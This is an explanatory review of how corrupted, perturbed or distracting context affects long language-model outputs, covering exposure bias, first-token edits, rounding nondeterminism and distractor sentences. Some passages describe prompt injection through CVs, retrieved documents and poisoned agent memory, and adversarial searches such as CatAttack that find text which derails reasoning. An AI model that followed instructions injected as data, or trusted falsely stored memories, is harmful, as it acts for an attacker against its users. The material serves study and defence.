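# How corrupted prompts and context cause lasting errors in long language model outputs

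## How earlier text steers what a language model writes next

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model's context is everything it uses to write the next token: the developer's instructions, the user's question, attached documents, the earlier conversation and the model's own output so far. The part of the context before a particular token is that token's prefix.

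Because of this design, a new instruction in the context can change a model's behaviour without any retraining. The same design also makes models easy to mislead. A false statement near the start of the context enters the calculation of every token after it, whether it came from a user's mistake, a web page or the model itself. The damage can last to the end of a long answer, though sometimes the output soon returns to normal.

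### One token at a time

At each position, the model computes a next-token distribution, which gives the probability of every token in its vocabulary given the prefix. Separate software then picks one token, either by taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). In sampling, a setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. The chosen token is added to the prefix, and the model repeats the calculation. Models that work this way are called autoregressive.

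Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the output. The probability of the whole output is then

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability. The third token, $y_3$, appears to the right of the bar in the factor for $y_4$ and in every later factor, so the model conditions every later token on it. Suppose a problem requires 17 × 24 and the model writes 418 instead of 408. If the next step adds 50, the wrong product is now evidence about what should follow, and 468 becomes a likely continuation. But the original question is still in the context too, and it is evidence for 458.

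Repetition loops show this effect clearly. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) studied loops in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of open models. As a loop went on, the repeated token's lead over the next most likely token grew and then levelled off, so early repetitions made later ones harder to escape. Farid also built three controllers that removed exact repetition, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid attributes this to the model being trapped by the context rather than by random sampling.

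Under the chain rule, later tokens depend on earlier ones, but that dependence could make an error either grow or fade. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) argues that because the decoder "irrevocably" appends each token, small early deviations grow exponentially until the reasoning collapses. Ordinary decoding does append tokens irrevocably, but exponential growth does not follow from that. The paper measures deviation as the gap in log-probability between the model's most probable token and the token it actually sampled, so a harmless rare synonym counts as a large deviation.

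### Changed distribution, changed wording, wrong answer

To find out, researchers usually make a perturbation, a deliberate change to the context, and compare the output with and without it. The most direct comparison is between next-token distributions. Let $P$ be the distribution after the clean prefix and $Q$ the distribution after the altered one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

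$$D_{KL}(P \| Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $w$ in the vocabulary. In words: draw tokens from $P$ and average, on a log scale, how much more probable they were under $P$ than under $Q$. The result is zero only if the two distributions match. It becomes infinite if $Q$ gives zero probability to a token that $P$ allows, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the value. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

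$$D_{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \| M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \| M)$$

It is symmetric and, with natural logarithms, never exceeds about 0.69.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, "yes" and "no". The clean prefix gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the altered prefix gives them 60% and 40%. The KL divergence is 0.23 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.06, but greedy decoding produces "yes" both times. If the perturbation instead moves "yes" from 51% to 49%, greedy decoding switches to "no", even though the KL divergence is under 0.001.

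A model's wording can change without affecting whether its answer is correct. If the first token differs, so that the output begins with "It comes to" instead of "The answer is", the rest of the text can be different and still reach the same number. Showing that an answer is wrong requires checking it against the truth, which measures of distance between texts or distributions don't do. Two runs of the same unaltered prompt can also differ through sampling or rounding alone, which sets a noise floor for these comparisons. A study that reports large divergences has therefore shown sensitivity, but it needs a separate measurement to show damage.

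### Trained on correct text, run on its own

The oldest worry about corrupted prefixes is that a language model's own mistakes will lead it to make more. Developers commonly train language models by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of an existing text from the true tokens before it. In use, the model must continue from tokens it generated itself. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) warned in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that early mistakes can quickly grow, because they become input and may put the model in situations that never came up in training. Later that year, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, because training exposes the model to real data and never to its own predictions.

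Bengio and colleagues' remedy was to choose at random, at each training position, whether to feed in the true previous token or the model's own guess, and to use the guesses more often as training went on. On an image-captioning task, this raised a standard score of overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Using uniformly random tokens instead of the model's guesses still gave a score of 29.2, so some of the gain may have come from practice with noise of any sort. A model that always trained on its own guesses scored only 11.2.

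In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how bad exposure bias was, which the work above had not done. They reasoned that if a model's own text is a poor prefix, replacing it with real text should make the continuation much better. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles, gave it real or model-generated prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, and scored what it wrote next. Real prefixes helped by about 1% or less, and the advantage did not grow with the length of the prefix. Human raters saw gaps of about 1% in quality and 3% in consistency with the context, again with no strong upward trend.

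Heavier damage to the prefix did have a measurable effect. When He and colleagues replaced 30% of the prefix tokens at random, the quality score fell by around 10%. Shuffling the words of the prefix nearly doubled the Jensen–Shannon distance between a smaller model's predictions and those of the reference model it had learned from. But when they let the model continue writing after a shuffled prefix, the effect of the shuffling shrank as the new text got longer, which they called self-recovery.

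The experiment is a good one and should lower confidence that errors must compound, but its reach is limited. The prefixes were short, and an encyclopedia-style paragraph, unlike a long calculation, has no final answer that a single mistake can ruin.

More recent measurements look worse for the models, at least at first sight. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", using models that handle images as well as text. It adds up the KL divergence between student and teacher token by token, once on reference text and once on the student's own text, and finds that the gap between the two totals widens with length. Because these are running totals, a constant small penalty per token would also widen the gap. *DistillLens* (2026) handles this better with a measure called excess accumulated error, which subtracts the total error expected without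 exposure bias and expresses the remainder as a percentage.

In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied current reasoning models, which write long step-by-step text before they answer. They compared a student model's next-token distributions after its own reasoning with those after its teacher's reasoning, and the KL divergence between them generally rose as the text got longer. The teacher's distributions diverged in the same way, so a weaker model's prefix also affects a stronger model's predictions. These results are evidence that the two prefixes lead to increasingly different predictions, but they are weaker evidence that errors accumulate, because two correct solutions to one problem also grow less alike as they go on.

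### Who else writes into the prefix

The chain rule has no term for who wrote each token. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says that a model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions: "there is only ever 'next token'". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes many security flaws in language model applications to data and instructions reaching the model through one channel.

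That matters most for agents, which are programs that let a model call tools in a loop and feed the results back into its context. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of how attackers can reach such agents, describe the inputs in similar terms. Besides the developer, the following can put text into a prefix:

- Users, through the question and the rest of the conversation.
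- Retrieved documents. A search program looks for passages that resemble the query and appends them to the context.
- Tools such as web browsers, databases and code runners, whose output comes back as text.
- Stored memory, which carries notes from one session into the next.
- Other agents, through messages.
- The model itself, whose every token becomes context for the following ones.

Siu and colleagues give the example of a cooking assistant that finds a recipe and orders the ingredients. Its user has logged in and its pantry database belongs to the system, but the recipe blogs it reads could contain anything. The model receives text from all three sources as one stream of tokens.

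An agent's long-term memory outlasts the conversation. The agent needs a memory policy, a rule for what earlier text to keep, drop or summarise. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found four ways for text to enter long-term storage. An input can explicitly instruct the agent to save text, or a standing rule can tell the agent to save whatever seems useful. The agent may also summarise its history when the context fills up, or write up a finished task as a procedure to reuse. The summarising step typically treats all text in the context alike, regardless of its source. A false memory has to be written successfully only once, whereas an ordinary injected instruction must be in the context each time it is to work. Across the two agents tested, attacks succeeded about half the time on average.

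How the bad text got there also affects what an experiment can show. Some corruption is accidental, such as a typing error, an outdated document, or the model's own arithmetic mistake. Some is random noise that researchers add on purpose, as He and colleagues did by replacing tokens. Some comes from an adversary who chooses the words for their effect. In prompt injection, the attacker supplies text as data and the model follows it as an instruction. David C describes a job applicant who hides an order to approve the application in a CV. NIST separates attackers who can query the model themselves from those who control a document or web page that the model will later read. An adversary can try many wordings and keep the one that works, so a model that handles random noise well on average may still do badly against an attack.

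### How long an error lasts

A sustained error raises the rate of further errors well after the corrupted text, unlike an isolated wrong token or step. Recovery means that the model returns to correct output while the corrupted text is still in the context. A toy model with two states illustrates the difference. Its numbers don't come from an experiment.

Let each step of a long answer be either correct or wrong. After a correct step, the next one is wrong with probability $a$. After a wrong step, the next one is correct with probability $r$. If $e_t$ is the chance that step $t$ is wrong, then

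$$e_{t+1} = a(1 - e_t) + (1 - r)e_t = a + (1 - a - r)e_t$$

We can compare two runs of the process, one from a correct start and one from a corrupted start. Subtracting one run's equation from the other's cancels the constant term $a$, so each step multiplies the gap between the runs by $(1-a-r)$. The gap starts at 1 and is $(1-a-r)^t$ after $t$ steps. Both runs settle at the same long-run share of wrong steps, $a/(a+r)$.

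With $a = 0.01$ and $r = 0.05$, 29% of the gap remains after 20 steps. The corrupted run is then wrong 41% of the time and the clean run 12%, and both rates are moving toward 17%. Raising $r$ to 0.5 shrinks the gap to below 3% of its initial size after five steps and practically zero after 20, and lowers the long-run error rate to 2%. Lowering $a$ to 0.001 while keeping $r$ at 0.05 also brings the long-run error rate down to 2%, but 35% of the gap remains after 20 steps. A model can therefore be very accurate from a clean start but slow to recover from a bad one, and ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal this.

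Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, built a working version of this model to score mathematical reasoning. They call the two probabilities break and repair, and re-estimate both from the text at every step. They note that some earlier scoring methods treat everything after the first error as invalid, which amounts to setting $r$ to zero. Their scorer beat a leading alternative by an average of 5.6% when it guided a search for solutions, but this gain cannot be attributed to modelling repair alone, because the scorer learned from final answers as well as from labelled steps.

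In practice, $r$ varies with the kind of error. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) models two wrong states with separate recovery rates, one for malformed commands, which the software running them reports as failures, and one for well-formed commands that do the wrong thing without triggering a failure report. In its model, a poisoned context lowers the chance of a correct step but does not make every step wrong.

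The value of $a$ can also vary. In a model from the appendix to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), each earlier error raises the later failure rate, which at step $t$ is roughly $\bar{q}(1+c)^{t-1}$, where $\bar{q}$ is the failure rate with a clean history and $c$ is the strength of the effect. With $\bar{q} = 0.01$ and $c = 0.1$, the rate is 6% at step 20 and exceeds 100% by step 50, where the formula is no longer valid. The formula is a qualitative sketch that was not fitted to data, and it leaves out repair. Experiments on long tasks have tested directly for such a rise, which they call self-conditioning.

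How an error arose and how far it has spread may also affect whether the model recovers. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) starts from the idea that recovery depends on the evidence left in the context. If the model miscopies a number from the question, it can still find the right number there. If it miscalculates a new value, it has to redo the calculation to find the mistake. If several later lines already contain the wrong value, they all serve as evidence for it. The paper therefore predicts the most recovery from copying errors and the least from errors that have spread, which would make $r$ fall each time the model reuses a mistake.

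## One changed token at the start of a long answer

Changing a single token is about the mildest test of whether early text has a lasting effect. Reasoning models suit this test because nearly all their reasoning traces open with one of a handful of words. *Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied three small open models of 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1 model. At least 92% of traces began with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First" on 500 school-level word problems from GSM8K, and practically all did on the 500 competition problems of MATH-500. Traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright" ran much longer than the others, and the gap remained when the researchers made the models start their traces for each question with each word in turn.

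None of these words is an error, so the experiment tests how long an early token's influence lasts, and only indirectly whether that influence does harm.

### Replacing the word after the fact

"First" might lead to a terse plan, and the plan alone might then make the solution short, with no further effect from the opening word. To check this, Liu and colleagues let a model write a trace, kept its first 200 tokens and replaced only the first one. The model then continued from the edited prefix. They drew three continuations per trace and compared them with three from the unedited prefix, so the baseline included ordinary sampling variation.

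The first word still affected the length of the reasoning after 199 unchanged tokens. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 1,461 more tokens of reasoning when the trace began with "Okay" or "Alright", 525 when it began with "First", and 419 when it began with "To". In a problem about goldfish sales, the edited trace had the ungrammatical opening "First, so I need to figure out", but the 7-billion-parameter model still reached the right answer, 110, in 224 more tokens. The original continuation took 659 tokens because the model kept rechecking the same result.

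On MATH-500, the replacement also affected how many answers were correct. In these results the other 199 tokens again stayed the same:

| Model | Replacement | Reasoning tokens still to come | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | "Okay" or "Alright" → "First" | 3,343 → 2,234 | 78.5% → 77.3% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | "To" or "First" → "Okay" | 266 → 2,260 | 62.8% → 70.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | "Okay" or "Alright" → "First" | 2,796 → 1,859 | 88.6% → 87.8% |
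| Qwen, 7 billion | "To" or "First" → "Okay" | 240 → 1,104 | 71.3% → 79.9% |
| Llama, 8 billion | "Okay" or "Alright" → "First" | 3,101 → 2,339 | 81.4% → 81.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion | "To" or "First" → "Okay" | 278 → 1,992 | 53.4% → 66.8% |

Shortening the reasoning cost little, but lengthening it raised accuracy by 8 to 13 points. When the researchers held only 49 tokens fixed, the Llama model's gain was nearly 20 points, from 58.6% to 78.1%. A harmless opening word can thus cost a model many correct answers, and changing the word partway through wins a good share of them back. (The two directions in the table cover different traces. A short trace qualified only if it ran to 200 tokens, which probably favours harder problems.)

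The effect was weaker on other tasks. Switching to a short opening cut the remaining reasoning by 5–13% on programming tasks and by 15–42% on logic puzzles.

### The same text under two openings

To find where in a trace the first word still matters, Liu and colleagues compared the model's predictions under two openings while keeping all the later text identical. The measurement works like this:

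1. Take an existing trace and set its first token aside.
2. For a given position, build two prefixes. One contains the question, the word "First" and the trace's text up to that position. The other is the same except that it has "Okay" in place of "First".
3. Run the model on both prefixes and record the two next-token distributions. The next token comes from the existing trace, whatever the model predicts.
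4. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, then repeat at the next position.

The model doesn't generate the text in either version, so every token after the first stays identical and there is no sampling noise. If the model's predicted distributions differ at the 900th token, the changed first token caused the difference, apart from any rounding error.

The first word had little direct influence at most positions. On the two mathematics sets, the most sensitive 10% of positions accounted for 69–82% of the total divergence. The peaks in divergence were larger and closer together near the start, but some came late in the trace. This pattern differs from the two-state model of the previous section, in which the gap between two runs shrinks by the same factor at every step.

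These bursts seem to depend on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier tokens to compute a new one. Attention to the first token was higher at sensitive positions, though the rank correlation was modest (0.32 to 0.40). A more direct test blocked attention to the first token only at the sensitive positions. On the mathematics sets, this reduced the difference in length between "First" and "Okay" traces by 51–96%, although it affected fewer than a quarter of positions. Blocking this attention at every third position, sensitive or not, reduced the difference less.

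In another test, the model sampled its next token at sensitive positions from the distribution it would have had under the other opening. "First" traces became 3.7 to 7.9 times as long, and "Okay" traces became 53–90% shorter. Sensitive positions are defined as those where the two openings favour different words, so using the other opening's distribution there should reproduce much of its effect on length. The blocking result is therefore better evidence about the mechanism.

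It has gaps, however. On programming tasks, blocking every third position worked better than blocking the sensitive ones in two of the three models. On the mathematics sets, some of the difference in length remained, perhaps because later tokens had already absorbed information from the first and passed it on. The tests treat the sensitive positions as a group, so they don't show which ones matter. All three models learned from the same teacher, so other model families may behave differently.

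### Letting both versions run

In ordinary use, the model continues from its own text in each version, so every token that differs between versions also changes the prefix for later tokens. Comparing free-running outputs therefore mixes the effect of the original change with the effects of the differences that follow it.

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) followed this process starting from a change smaller than a token. They used the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and, without changing the prompt's words, added tiny random amounts to its embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model first converts tokens into. They then ran the model with greedy decoding from many slightly different starting points and compared the runs in pairs.

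In roughly 90% of pairs, both runs chose the same tokens at first. The perturbation was detectable only in the hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally for each token, and the distance between the two runs' hidden states could even shrink. At some later step, the remaining difference was enough to change which token ranked highest. The texts then diverged quickly until the difference between them was near its maximum.

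The researchers also limited how far back the model could attend. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never separated. With very short windows they separated almost at once, and with long ones they separated reliably but later. With windows of intermediate length, they never separated. By the time the perturbed prompt had left the window, the model had filled it with the same tokens in every run, so no difference remained. Dropping old text can therefore erase a perturbation if it has not yet changed a generated token.

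### Why a single growth rate is hard to measure

Physicists describe this kind of sensitivity with the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. A finite-time version covers a limited stretch. If $d(t)$ is the distance between two runs at token $t$, the exponent over the next $\Delta t$ tokens is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\Delta t} \ln \frac{d(t + \Delta t)}{d(t)}$$

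If the distance grows from 0.001 to 0.004 over ten tokens, $\lambda$ is about 0.14 per token. A negative $\lambda$ means the runs are converging. In a chaotic system, the long-run exponent is positive even for arbitrarily small initial differences, and the trajectories stay within a bounded region.

In Jaca and colleagues' runs, the exponent was negative while the tokens matched and turned positive when one token changed. The distance stopped growing soon afterwards. The exponent therefore depends on which stretch of text the calculation covers.

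The measured exponent also depends on the size of the perturbation. Suppose, as an invented example, that an initial difference of 0.001 changes the 50th token and the runs end up 0.5 apart. The exponent is then 0.12 per token. If a difference of 0.0001 changes the same token to the same alternative, the texts are the same as before and the runs end up equally far apart, but the exponent is 0.17. If the difference is so small that no token changes within those 50 steps, the exponent may be negative. The standard definition takes the limit as the initial difference approaches zero, and in that limit greedy decoding gives the same text unless two tokens are exactly tied.

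Jaca and colleagues therefore say that a robust global estimate is impossible because tokens are discrete. They prefer the first-divergence time, which is the number of tokens written before two runs first differ. Another difficulty, Farid points out, is that the context grows with every token, so generation never returns to an earlier state. The terms "loop" and "attractor" can describe only the recent tokens.

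A different kind of feedback avoids both problems. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) fed the model the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their predicted probabilities, as its next input instead of a single chosen token. Each new average replaced the last one after a fixed prompt, so the context never grew. This makes the system smooth enough to calculate its finite-time exponents properly. The process either settled into repeating text or wandered chaotically, depending on the temperature and on a vector added to the model's internal state.

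Jones then reran the smallest model, changing only how requests were grouped. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones. These measurements show that a trained language model can behave chaotically when run this way. But Jones says that ordinary generation, with sampled tokens and a growing context, is a different system. "Chaos" is still more an analogy than a measured property of ordinary generation.

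### Whether longer reasoning dampens a change

A theoretical paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR appears to point the other way. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, argue that more reasoning steps reduce the effect of a perturbed input but can never remove it. They represent the question as a vector $x$ and the state of the reasoning after step $k$ as another vector, $h_k = f(h_{k-1}, x)$. The state before the first step is zero. The theorem assumes that $f$ is Lipschitz continuous, which means that fixed constants limit how much it can magnify a difference:

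$$\|f(h, x) - f(h', x')\| \le \gamma \|h - h'\| + C \|x - x'\|$$

Here $\gamma$ limits how much of an existing difference survives a step. $C$ limits how much the altered question adds at each step, since it stays in the context throughout. If the perturbation is $\delta$ and the resulting difference after $K$ steps is $\varepsilon_K$, then

$$\|\varepsilon_K\| \le \left( A\gamma^K + \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\left(1 - \gamma^K\right) \right) \|\delta\|$$

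where $A$ is the largest possible ratio of the difference after step one to the size of the perturbation. The paper also assumes that $\gamma$ is below 1. As $K$ grows, the bound then approaches $C\|\delta\|/(1-\gamma)$, which is not zero.

Neither of the paper's two conclusions follows from this. The bound falls with more steps only if $A$ is greater than $C/(1-\gamma)$. But both versions start from the same zero state, so the difference after step one is at most $C\|\delta\|$. $A$ is therefore at most $C$, and the bound can't fall. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $A = C = 1$, it rises from 1.5 after one step to 1.75 after two, and approaches 2. A non-zero limit also doesn't prove that some effect must remain, because the true effect can be smaller than an upper bound, or even zero.

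The two conclusions therefore rest on the experiments. Wang and colleagues gave four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the same questions with 11 to 29 differently worded prompts. They scored how much the final answers disagreed, from 0 if all were the same to 1 if all were different. As they raised the number of requested reasoning steps from 1 to 16, disagreement fell and then levelled off. Larger models' answers also varied less. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama 3.1 scored 0.467 at 8 billion parameters and 0.232 at 70 billion.

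These results are consistent with the claim but do not prove it. The models did not reliably write the number of steps requested, so the researchers grouped answers by the number of steps they counted in the text. That number can also reflect the difficulty of the question. The paper's estimates of $\gamma$ range from 0.014 to 0.896, all below 1. However, it gets these values by treating the bound as an exact equation, so they are weak evidence that the assumption holds.

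There is no real conflict with *Chaos in reason*, because the theorem describes a continuous process and leaves out the choice of a token. With greedy decoding, an arbitrarily small difference between hidden states can swap two nearly tied tokens. The swap changes the next input by a fixed amount, so no finite $\gamma$ can bound the change relative to the original difference. An appendix extends the theorem to questions made of many tokens, but it still leaves out the choice of output tokens. The shrinking distances that Jaca and colleagues saw while the tokens matched are consistent with a $\gamma$ below 1, but the theorem no longer applies after a token changes.

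The two papers also measure different outcomes. Jaca and colleagues tracked hidden states and sentence meanings, while Wang and colleagues compared final answers. In the first-token experiment, the text changed far more than the answers did. On GSM8K, switching to a short opening after 200 tokens cut the remaining reasoning by 49–71% but lowered accuracy by at most 3.1 points.

### Runs that separate with no change of prompt

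Even greedy decoding has some baseline variation between runs because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type and number of processors and on the batch size (how many requests the system handles together), none of which users of a commercial service control.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models under 12 hardware and batch settings to measure how much the outputs varied. They used greedy decoding throughout, which in theory gives the same text every time. Results varied most for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the settings. The length of its answer to a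 given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

The 9-point variation in accuracy is less serious than it sounds, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and 9 points is fewer than three of them. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the standard deviation was about 1 point. The variation in length is harder to dismiss. For an ordinary Qwen model of the same size, it was only 211 tokens on AIME, although that model also had a much lower limit on output length. With 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), both kinds of variation vanished on AIME for the DeepSeek model and nearly vanished on MATH-500.

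Outputs begin to diverge where the top two tokens are nearly tied. In one pair of runs, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% under one setting, and "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% under the other. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined such flips by running the same models on the same hardware in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. Between 49% and 100% of outputs differed, depending on the model and task. In the model they studied most closely, the rounding error that built up inside the network was about the same whether or not a token flipped. But the median gap between the scores of the top two tokens was about 0.00001 where outputs diverged and 5.9 in matched cases where they agreed.

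This led to a partial remedy that needs little extra computation. At the roughly 1% of steps with a very small gap, the researchers recalculated only the final scores in 32-bit arithmetic. On one type of processor, this raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points, but the benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more.

### Why exact match overstates the effect

In these percentages, an output counts as different if even one token differs, so longer outputs have more chances to count as different. If each token has an independent probability $q$ of changing, the chance that $n$ tokens all match is $(1-q)^n$. With $q = 2.3\%$, about 63% of 20-token outputs would match exactly, but only 10% of 100-token outputs and practically no 1,000-token outputs would, even though the model would be equally sensitive at each token in all three cases.

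Real flips are not independent, because one flip changes the prefix for every later token. For example, in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made a tiny change to a 1.5-billion-parameter model partway through training, then continued training the original and the changed version on the same data. Given the same text, the two models disagreed on the most probable next token at 2.3% of positions. When each model generated its own text with greedy decoding, only 64% of their outputs were identical.

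Checking what an output does measures the damage better than comparing tokens. Du and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model write programs in both number formats. Only 26.2% of the programs matched token for token, but 97.6% had the same result, pass or fail, when run against tests. The same model was less consistent on GSM8K, where changing the format altered whether the final answer was correct for 19% of problems. If a perturbed prompt also changed the correctness of 19% of that model's GSM8K answers, its effect would be no larger than that of rounding.

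## Distracting sentences added to a question

A distractor is text added to a question that changes neither the problem nor its correct answer. It contains no injected command and no failed solution for the model to copy. An early test set, GSM-IC, added irrelevant context to school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell substantially, according to a summary in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026).

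A distractor can make the final answer wrong, or it can lengthen the reasoning trace until the model wastes a lot of computation or hits the output limit without answering. Either problem can occur without the other, so they need separate measurements.

### Copies of a false equation

In *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) showed that adding an argument for a wrong answer to a question could easily make language models fail at even single-digit sums. They had one model write the arguments, inserted each into an arithmetic question for a second model, and kept the ones that worked. All the models they tested, including PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Claude 2, failed on some of these questions. Getting a model to give one particular wrong answer was almost as easy as getting any wrong answer, and larger PaLM 2 models were not clearly more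 resistant.

A simpler attack left out the argument. The researchers asked for 2 + 2, added copies of a line that gave the answer as 10, and compared the probabilities of "4" and "10" as the next token. A small PaLM 2 model favoured 10 after very few copies. After reinforcement learning on the written arguments, the same model favoured 4 until the context held thousands of copies.

That is a large gain, but the test covers one sum and one next token. The training also had side effects. After about 1,000 training steps, the model became much worse at copying text when it had only two examples to follow. It did worst on equations, true or false. Small changes to the end of the prompt could also make an attack start or stop working.

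### Searching for a sentence that works on any problem

Attackers have looked for text that causes errors whatever the question is. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes a search for such text on a deliberately simple reading-comprehension model. The resulting triggers succeeded on nearly half of "who", "when" and "where" questions, and some also worked on three models that were not used in the search.

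Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, applied the idea to reasoning models and mathematics. Their method, CatAttack, does its searching on DeepSeek V3, an ordinary model that is much cheaper to query than DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. It works like this:

1. Take 2,000 mathematics problems and drop the 382 that V3 gets wrong anyway.
2. Have GPT-4o add some text before or after a problem without changing the problem's own words.
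3. Give the result to V3 and have a judge model compare its answer with the known one.
4. If V3 is right, show GPT-4o the failed attempt and let it try again, up to 20 times.

The search succeeded on 574 of the remaining 1,618 problems, or 35%. When the researchers gave those 574 altered problems to R1, it got 114 wrong. They checked the 114 by hand and found that only about 60% kept the original meaning. R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those, which leaves roughly 55 genuine failures, or about a tenth of the 574 altered problems.

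From these the researchers picked three sentences that did not depend on the problem: a piece of financial advice, a fact about cats, and a question suggesting a particular number as the answer. They added each one to 225 sampled problems and compared the error rate with that on the unaltered problems. They also tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs:

| Added sentence | Error rate of R1, relative to normal | Error rate of the Qwen model, relative to normal |
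|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 1.7 times | 1.94 times |
| Fact about cats | 1.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Suggested answer | 2.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Any of the three | 3.0 times | 2.83 times |

The paper's headline result comes from the last row. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, which the abstract describes as an increase of more than 300%, although tripling is an increase of 200%. The bigger problem is that this row counts a failure if the model fails with any of the three sentences, which gives it three chances to fail. If the sentences had no effect and each attempt failed independently 1.5% of the time, at least one of three attempts would fail 4.4% of the time. The same calculation for the Qwen model gives 8.2%, close to the reported 8.0%. Real errors cluster on hard problems, so chance alone would probably produce somewhat lower rates, but the tripling is still weak evidence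 that the sentences cause errors.

The single-sentence rows are more informative and show a smaller effect. The abstract also states that the fact about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but in the table it made no difference to R1. The suggested answer doubled R1's errors, but it is a false hint rather than irrelevant text. The financial advice added about one percentage point to R1's error rate, or two to three problems in 225. CatAttack provides fairly good evidence that a search can find a damaging sentence for a particular problem, but much weaker evidence for sentences that work on any problem.

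### Long traces and endless ones

The effect on length looks larger. Rajeev and colleagues counted how often the response to a problem with an added sentence exceeded the original response by a given factor:

| Model | Over 1.5 times as long | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
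| Qwen trained on R1 | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

Some of this is ordinary variation. The table gives no figures for a second run of the unaltered problem, and the rounding experiments showed that the length of a reasoning trace can vary by thousands of tokens when the prompt stays the same. The extreme cases are harder to explain as noise. On one geometry problem, R1 originally gave the correct answer, 61, in 2,346 tokens. With a suggested answer of about 175 added, it used 16,420 tokens, ran into contradictions and settled on 175.

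That response was long and wrong, but it did end. In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish "excessive reflection", in which the model goes back over similar issues and adds little that is new, from "persistent looping", in which it repeats identical text until it reaches its output limit. A cap on length would cut off both, along with useful long reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish these states of reasoning during generation by tracking how the model divides its attention between the prompt and its own output, and how similar its attention patterns over the two are. A small classifier using these measurements identified the state with an average score (micro-F1) of 89.8% across five models. Warning signs appeared before the model began repeating itself. Shifting its attention back toward the normal pattern cut the share of looping outputs by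 an average of 9.8 percentage points. The method needs access to the model's internals, so only those running the model can use it.

### Distractors that resemble the problem

The CatAttack sentences have almost nothing to do with the problems they accompany. Text that looks relevant does more harm. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models on 11 existing datasets under four conditions: no distractor, a random document, an unrelated chat history, and a "hard negative", which is text that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. These are some of the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the test:

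| Task | No distractor | Random document | Unrelated chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Questions across several documents (MultihopRAG) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
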